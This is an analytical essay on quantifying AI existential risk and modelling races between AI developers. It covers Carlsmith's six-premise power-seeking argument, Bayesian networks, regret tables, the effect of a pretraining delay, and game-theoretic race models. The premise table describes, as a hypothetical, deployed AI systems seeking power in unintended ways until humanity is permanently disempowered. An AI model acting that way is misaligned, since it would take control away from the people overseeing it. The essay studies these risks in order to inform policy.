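Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of arithmetic to an argument about AI risk. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in April 2021, divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. An existential catastrophe here means, roughly, a permanent loss of most of the potential value of humanity's future.

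| Premise | Probability, given the premises above |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 0.80 |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
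| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging effects | 0.65 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.051, or about 5 per cent. A reader who disagrees can now identify which premise they dispute. Changing the third premise alone from 0.40 to 0.80, for example, raises the result to about 10 per cent. The table also shows where further research could raise the estimate most. Certainty about the third premise would raise it to nearly 13 per cent, whereas certainty about the last would raise it only to 5.4 per cent.

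In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Doubling the probability of the third premise would have that effect, and would mean that alignment is harder than Carlsmith had thought. Doubling the probability of the fifth would have the same effect, but would mean that society is worse at containing the damage. These two changes would suggest different policies, so a revised total is much less informative than revised probabilities for all six premises.

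One objection is that long chains of premises tend to produce probability estimates that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the odds for the later stages should have been higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

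Multiplying the probabilities is valid, provided each one is conditional on the earlier premises. In Carlsmith's case, this is hard for the person estimating the fifth premise, who has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. But people also tend to overrate detailed stories, because each added detail makes a story more vivid while making it less probable, and dividing the story into steps is a good defence against that. One check is to estimate the total probability directly as well, then look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

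The estimate also depends on how the analyst divides the argument into premises, because each added premise with a probability below 1 lowers the product unless the analyst raises the others to compensate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, maps Carlsmith's premises onto a slightly different set of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from use.

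The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, as Carlsmith says. If the first premise is false, the calculation treats the world as safe from this particular danger, but people might still use less capable AI to build weapons. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is therefore an estimate for one route, and anyone who quotes it as the total risk from AI is making a mistake. If a second, independent route also had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.75 per cent.

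The 5 per cent estimate is also falsely precise. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 per cent. Few people could defend a choice between 0.40 and 0.50 for the third premise, so the calculation can't distinguish risks that differ by a factor of six. General doubts about risk probabilities apply here too. The usual reply, that words like "plausible" hide the same uncertainty, is correct, and it justifies publishing the six numbers with ranges around them, but not putting 5 per cent in a law.

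### Claims that depend on one another

A Bayesian network represents an argument better than a chain does when one fact bears on several premises. It is a diagram in which each claim has arrows coming from the claims it directly depends on, and a table giving its probability for every combination of those claims being true or false.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI progresses very quickly. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that developers deploy misaligned systems and, separately, a 60 per cent chance that governments fail to contain the damage such systems would do. If progress is slower, both chances are 20 per cent. Each of the two failures then has an overall probability of 40 per cent, and someone who treated them as unrelated would put the chance of both at 16 per cent. The network gives 20 per cent, because fast progress makes both more likely:

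0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20

Researchers can also use the same network to work backwards from evidence. If developers turned out to have deployed misaligned systems, the probability that progress is fast would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of a failure to contain the damage would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. The network can also represent a policy. A measure that guaranteed slow progress would cut the chance of both failures occurring to 4 per cent, but only if the arrows from speed to the failures represent causation and not just correlation.

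The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew a large diagram of this kind for the debate about advanced AI. It connected hypotheses about how soon powerful systems will arrive, how suddenly they will improve, and whether safety research will keep up. The project's 2022 report focused on the diagram's structure and left most of the numbers for later. Even without numbers, such a diagram can show that two people disagree about regulation because they disagree about a hypothesis several steps earlier, such as how suddenly AI will improve.

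Building these diagrams by hand is slow. The project's automated successor, AMTAIR, uses language models to extract claims and the links between them from written arguments and turn them into a network. This could make it practical to compare dozens of policy papers. But a language model may add a link or a probability that the author never gave, so a person still has to check the network against the text.

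Networks solve the problem of correlated premises and can include as many routes to disaster as their authors think of. But they make false precision worse, because a claim that depends on five others, each true or false, needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. Experts who struggled to estimate the six probabilities in Carlsmith's argument will be guessing at most of these.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

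Another approach is robust decision making, which doesn't require analysts to settle the probabilities first. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. All three are in dispute for advanced AI. Analysts run a proposed policy through many simulated futures, each combining the uncertain assumptions in a different way. They then look for the conditions that the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

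They tried this on the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly mainly in futures that combined much lower rainfall, smaller water imports and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency's managers could disagree about how likely that combination was and still start thinking about what they would do if it began to appear.

Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. For example, a government might be choosing between licensing AI developers now and only requiring them to report incidents until the danger is clearer. The figures below are invented and cover both the harm from AI and the burden of regulation.

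| Future | Cost: license now | Cost: reports only | Regret: license now | Regret: reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays manageable | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Dangerous systems arrive in ten years | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Dangerous systems arrive next year | 45 | 100 | 0 | 55 |

Reporting is the better policy in two of the three futures, but its largest regret is 55, against 25 for licensing. A government that wanted to minimise its largest regret would choose licensing.

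It can also calculate how likely the third future must be for licensing to have the lower expected cost. If the other two are equally likely, the threshold is about 24 per cent. Officials who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or well below that threshold.

The table can also help us find a better policy. Reporting fails only when danger arrives quickly, so the government could require reports now while setting up a licensing agency that can begin work at short notice. Suppose this combined policy costs 10 in the first future, 30 in the second and 60 in the third. Its regrets are then 5, 5 and 15, so its largest regret is smaller than that of either original policy.

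These methods still require judgement. Analysts choose the futures, and the result can depend on that choice as much as Carlsmith's result depends on the third premise. For example, the original ranking reverses if we add a future in which licensing holds back careful developers and a careless foreign rival overtakes them. If the loss in that future is 120 with licences and 40 with reports, licensing's worst regret becomes 80. Analysts also have to put harm from AI and the burden of regulation on a single scale, which people who disagree about the value of outcomes may refuse to do. And a policy that fails in 30 per cent of a thousand simulated futures doesn't necessarily have a 30 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts decided how many futures of each type to simulate.

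### Six weeks of delay, or two to three days

A recent estimate shows how much can depend on a few assumptions. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a halt to AI development but argued for slowing down enough to get through this period safely. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

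The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. Amodei was comparing six weeks with a company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much later a technical milestone would be reached, so both could be right.

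Lifland states in passing the most important assumption, which is that Anthropic delays a training run "while not stopping R&D". If all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, its milestones would slip by about six weeks. Because research continues, most of that time isn't lost.

How much is lost depends partly on whether further progress needs a newly pretrained model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the question unclear, but consider it plausible that later stages of training could be enough to turn existing models into AI that matches the best human researchers. They were discussing a different measure, a cap on how well pretrained models may predict text, but the same point applies here. They also warn that a company that holds back training but keeps improving its algorithms builds up unused improvements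 and can catch up quickly afterwards. For the same reason, a model pretrained in January would probably be better than one pretrained in November.

The estimate also depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. A small model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the feedback in one line:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by a hundred. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, while β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. METR built the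 model to forecast dates, not to study pauses. In a model of this kind, delaying a training run only postpones the rise in f that the new AI system would have brought, and leaves L and C unchanged.

This also explains why a shorter pause can produce a longer delay. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on capabilities. Lifland estimates that this rule, if kept up while AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The rule slows the feedback with every new model, while the six-week delay happens only once.

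The December 2025 version of the group's main forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, had 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that only some of them rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR found that changing just one of them, which governs whether AI's progress on longer and longer tasks speeds up, could move the forecast for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR could find this weakness because the parameter was public. By August 2026 the forecasters had listed the same problem among the "huge weaknesses" of that method, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

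The revised model soon did badly anyway. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR report on Anthropic to calculate that in November 2026 AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts had given a speed-up that large a chance of under 4 per cent. It isn't obvious whether this error would raise or lower the estimate of 2 to 3 days. If AI already contributes more to research than the model implied, Anthropic can get more done with its existing models during the six weeks, but it also loses more by not having the next one.

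A median can also hide the possibility of a much longer setback. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that existing models are good enough and the delay sets work back 2.5 days, and a 20 per cent chance that the new model was indispensable and the delay sets work back all 42. The median is still 2.5 days, but the average is more than 10. These probabilities are invented, but someone deciding whether such delays are worthwhile would want to know that the setback could be 42 days.

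The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic gained from the delay. The company said it wanted the time mainly to improve its next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. If this work prevented a theft, the delay would have been valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day they would have without it.

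The assumption about existing models can be partly tested, although nobody can observe what would have happened if pretraining had begun in November. If Anthropic's systems keep improving at their usual pace until January without new pretraining, the estimated delay of 2 to 3 days will look about right. If they stall, the true delay was probably longer. Outsiders can check the estimate only if Anthropic publishes the data.

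## What does a formal model add to a verbal argument?

A researcher who writes down the actors, choices and payoffs as a formal model can work out the conditions under which a verbal argument holds. Listing a proposal's assumptions, or putting probabilities on them, doesn't show what happens when the actors react to one another. If Anthropic delays a training run, for example, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up to take advantage of the delay. Some people argue that no company can risk slowing down because a rival would overtake it, while others argue that all companies will be careful because none wants a catastrophe. Both arguments sound reasonable, and it is hard to tell from the words alone when each one fails.

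### Explicit and implicit models

Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, points out in *Why Model?* (2008) that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model in their head. When people ask whether he can validate his model, he likes to ask the same about theirs. Nobody has written these implicit models down, checked that their assumptions are consistent, or worked out what follows from them.

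Once a model is explicit, other researchers can repeat the derivation and change one assumption at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. Epstein doubts anyone can test a mental model this second way. As with Carlsmith's premises, testing assumptions separately helps people find the one they disagree about.

Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, such as explaining something, finding a plausible range of outcomes, and deciding what data to collect. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes but can't predict when the next one will happen. Physicists looked for radio waves only after Maxwell's equations implied they existed. Epstein also thinks the best simple models are "fruitfully wrong". For example, the standard equations for epidemics leave out almost everything about how people live, but they show why a disease dies out when enough people are immune.

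Epidemiologists can check their equations against many past epidemics, but nobody has seen a race to build superintelligent AI end. Someone reasoning from an implicit model may also draw on unwritten experience that a simple explicit model leaves out. So although an explicit model is easier to criticise, it isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first well-known formal model of an AI race, in which competing developers trade speed against safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

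A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just under s − d, which is then also its expected payoff. It has no reason to overtake as long as

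s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 1, the same lead gives a safety of only 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Anyone could guess without the formula that a close and hostile race is dangerous. The formula adds that, in this model, halving the enmity raises the winner's safety exactly as much as doubling the lead.

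Working through the game also reveals other equilibria. Suppose again that d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, and that ties go to the leader. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the second team chooses 0.1, neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. This outcome is less plausible, since the second team would regret its choice if it happened to win. It is still an equilibrium, so d/e is the safest equilibrium but not the only one.

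The most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each of two teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1. The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know when they choose their safety levels:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
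| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

Now suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 1.1 and both teams know it. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 because it knows a rival is just behind, whereas it would choose 0.55 if it knew only its own capability. A large lead has the opposite effect. With capabilities of 0.5 and 1.9, the leader chooses complete safety under full information, but would choose 0.95 if it knew only its own capability. But close races are common enough that full information is more dangerous on average.

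This ranking doesn't always hold. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent when the teams know nothing, 82 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 73 per cent when both know everything. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

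### When firms can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once, before they can see what anyone else does. In September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

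Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

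Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by β, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at full speed, each one's profit grows at rate α − β. If both advance only as fast as safety does, at speed g, each one's profit grows at rate g(α − β).

A stream of profit that grows at rate k, when the firm discounts the future at rate r, is worth 1/(r − k) times its starting level. A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, since the firm may not survive to collect later profits. For two firms that start level with each other on the safety threshold, the values are

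joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get by racing. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

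If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is an effective hazard of 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing gives each firm 1/2.5 = 0.4 and joint racing gives 1/2.9 = 0.345. At a hazard of 0.3, joint racing gives 1/2.3 = 0.435, so both firms prefer it to joint pacing. Pacing can't last in that case, because either firm can guarantee itself at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does.

Even at a hazard of 0.9, though, racing remains an equilibrium. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α in growth, which is 1 in this example, because its rival keeps improving and taking customers. If both firms slow down, each loses only 0.5. Slowing down alone may also not reduce the risk at all, since a rival that started with the same capability will cross the threshold anyway.

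A leader can buy a little safety. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival, at 0.10, always races. The leader could keep pace with safety until the rival catches up and then race. That is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so it races. Once the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the short safe period is worth more than the growth it costs, and always racing stops being an equilibrium. With the example's numbers, the three regions are:

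| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. A firm should race if it expects its rivals to race, and pace if it expects them to pace, so both verbal arguments from the start of this section are correct here.

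Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But whether pacing firms slow down also depends on where they start, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms that start 0.05 above the threshold would wait, while two that start 0.1 above it would keep racing. If AI is already well ahead of safety research, the model gives less reason for hope than the table suggests.

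Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms keep new models secret for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unseen during that time, and it keeps the lead it has built even if its rival then starts racing too. Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing even without a delay, and above the upper one they can sustain it whatever the delay. Between the two, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is worth 0.4, while cheating is worth 0.382 if the delay is 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if it is 1 unit. The longest delay that firms can tolerate is about 0.61 units. The units are arbitrary, so this isn't a number of years. Outside evaluators who track what companies are building internally could shorten the delay.

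The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops can't restart, and that stopping ends all further risk from its work. If each firm thinks the other is fairly likely to be irrational, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

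Information about rivals' progress is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's because teams can use it differently. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use news of a close rival only to decide how many precautions to drop, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can use it to match a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. Whether AI companies should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how quickly their rivals could respond.

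### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how a race between AI labs affects the pace of AI development and the risk of catastrophe. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If they race, they use 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they use 0.06 per cent, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

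Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will wait. Under the common rule, the reduction has to exceed only the labs' discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. A lab choosing alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two labs bear the rest, and this triples the figure to 0.75 per cent. The lab also wants a better chance at the commercial prize for leading the market, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. A racing lab therefore waits another month only if doing so cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 per cent.

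Most of these numbers are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50 per cent, and set the strength of the contest for the prize to whatever value makes labs choose 50 per cent. So the contest accounts for everything the other two motives can't explain. Labs might also race because their leaders think the danger is much lower than 75 per cent, but in the model everyone shares the same estimate. Gan is open about most of this and calls the numbers a scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes labs choose to spend 50 per cent.

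The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as plentiful by the end. This growth is why labs that spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on research still get there eventually.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary restraint. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If the audits led every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the labs would race harder and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. Gan thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too. If only one lab slowed to the coordinated level, its rivals would cut their research from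 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can sustain a slow pace without any outside authority if the hazard is high enough. The main difference is that each of Gan's labs picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't offer to stay slow for as long as its rivals do, or speed up when one of them cheats. Gan lists this as a limitation and notes that letting labs respond to each other could change the result. Someone who agrees with Gan about the accord therefore has to believe that companies can't observe each other's speed, or wouldn't react to it.

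Secrecy also matters in Gan's model, but differently. If every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would take into account all the danger its research adds. As Gan acknowledges, real releases are late and incomplete. Foreign rivals can also read them.

### Does a worse catastrophe restrain anyone?

Companies and countries may not be more careful when a disaster would be worse, although many people expect them to be. Whether they are depends on what they think their rivals will do.

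*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one with fewer precautions. The country that builds artificial general intelligence first gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than a half.

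Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. These are the payoffs for one country when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 30:

| This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cost 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, cost 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, cost 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, cost 30 | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if neither did it (60 each instead of 50). This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country whose rival is careful prefers to be careful too, so the game becomes a coordination game, in which mutual care and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The change happens when the cost, c, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected advantage from accelerating alone, which is 20 here. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a large enough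 shared danger makes cooperation possible, provided each country can verify what the other is doing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to deploy. Suppose an AI system costs 10 to deploy, would be worth 20 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to anyone else, and has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 100. A developer that goes first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20, so it deploys even though it expects a loss. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the figures are −194 and −200, and going first is still better by 6.

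Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example, the region covers systems worth between 12.5 and 37.5 when the disaster costs 100, and between 12.5 and 262.5 when the disaster costs 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which developers act against their own interests.

The harm from a disaster cancels out because a developer that waits suffers the same disaster with the same probability. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. But the harm cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If neither side deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −14. Tan leaves this out because he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given.

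RAND's model contains the same cancellation. In the right-hand column of the table, where the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whether the cost is 10 or 30. Tan's conclusion therefore follows from RAND's model for a country that is convinced its rival will accelerate. The two papers agree on the logic but recommend different policies. Tan wants to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and have the winner share the prize, while Abraham and colleagues put more weight on verification. If a government thinks its rival might still choose restraint, verification deserves more of its effort.

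Tan also considers a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. For that developer the disaster doesn't cancel out, and a worse disaster gives it more reason to go first. If it gives its own safety work an 80 per cent chance of success and its rival's 70 per cent, a disaster with a loss of 100 adds 10 to the advantage of leading, and a loss of 1,000 adds 100.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

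People who think an agreement to stop the AI race is hopeless often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In August 2026, a philosophy teacher rejected this claim in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post mainly responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. Ash's reason was that a country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, whereas people who fear AI think that building a superintelligent system and using it are the same act. He concluded that a country would hold back only if it put the chance of doom well above 50 per cent.

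The post sets this out as a game in which each side either builds superintelligent AI or pauses. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing control of it costs D. If q is the probability of losing control, a side whose rival has paused can expect (1 − q)W − qD from building and nothing from pausing. It prefers to pause when

q > W / (W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and build if the other builds.

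So Ash and the post disagree mainly about how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. One reader replied that, for someone who wants to shape the whole future, winning could be at least as good as doom is bad. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The reader added that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may have a strong personal reason to hurry. The post's author doubted that government leaders think this way but accepted that the heads of AI companies might.

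Ash also worried about how bad it would be to lose. The post correctly shows that this doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other. Suppose q is 20 per cent, and the payoffs are 1 for winning and −9 for doom. If the payoff for losing to a rival is −1, a side should pause as long as it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will pause too. If the payoff for losing is −9, it has to be 80 per cent sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another sceptic quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued that any treaty would be very unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. Showing that the race is a stag hunt addresses the temptation but not the fear that the other side will break out, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

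Katja Grace, who led the expert survey that Dafoe used in 2018, goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, because going fast may not be good even for a selfish developer. Her doubt applies most strongly to actors who think the danger is high. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they should expect to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence. Developers' hurry therefore doesn't show that winning would be good for them.

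### Can modellers get any answer they want?

Modellers can, to some extent, choose the assumptions that give the answer they want, and a critic could conclude from these papers that they do. If Tan had let both sides refrain, or Gan had let labs respond to one another, their conclusions might have been different.

Someone arguing in words has the same freedom, but it is harder for readers to notice. A writer can easily move from "if our rivals are going to race, we should race" to "the race can't be stopped" without defending the step between them. In RAND's model, that step is the choice between two columns of a table. A reader who rejects Tan's conclusion can say exactly which assumption they disagree with.

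The mathematics also limits what a modeller can claim. Gan wanted the labs in the model to choose to spend half their computing power on research, but found that no strength of contest produces this if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. It also makes mistakes easier for readers to catch. In the proof that the suicide region grows, Tan subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, so the result has the wrong sign. The conclusion still holds once the order is corrected, which a reader can quickly check with a little calculus.

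A conclusion is also more convincing when it follows from models with different assumptions. In RAND's model, in the LessWrong post and in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the best response to a rival that is sure to race, even where both sides would gain from slowing down together. But this agreement is less convincing because the models also have a lot in common. All of them treat a company or a country as a single actor that calculates its payoff, and none includes voters, employees or courts who might change what that actor wants.

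For the same reason, it is hard to accept RAND's description of its model as "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but Abraham and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence is certain to arrive and that exactly one country will build it. They list many assumptions that could change the result, including that both countries see the risks the same way. A policymaker who reads only the summary could easily think the model is neutral about the race as well.

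The models don't show which of their assumptions are true. Armstrong and colleagues didn't measure how much speed a team gains by dropping precautions, and Fudenberg and Koh's hazard of 0.9 is only an illustration. But models help researchers decide what to measure, which was one of Epstein's reasons for building them. Before anyone modelled secrecy, few people would have thought to ask how many months pass between a company finishing an AI model and its rivals finding out how good it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, whether firms can pace at all depends on that delay.

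## What has been measured, and does it support the models?

Wallsten (2026) writes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that existing models of the AI race "lack empirical anchoring". Wallsten runs the Technology Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, and proposes a new institute to do the missing research, so a larger gap would strengthen the case for it. But the criticism is mostly fair, since modellers have usually picked illustrative numbers. Researchers can't rerun a real race between laboratories, but they can test parts of the theory on paid volunteers, on AI systems and on the documents that companies publish.

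### A race between strangers

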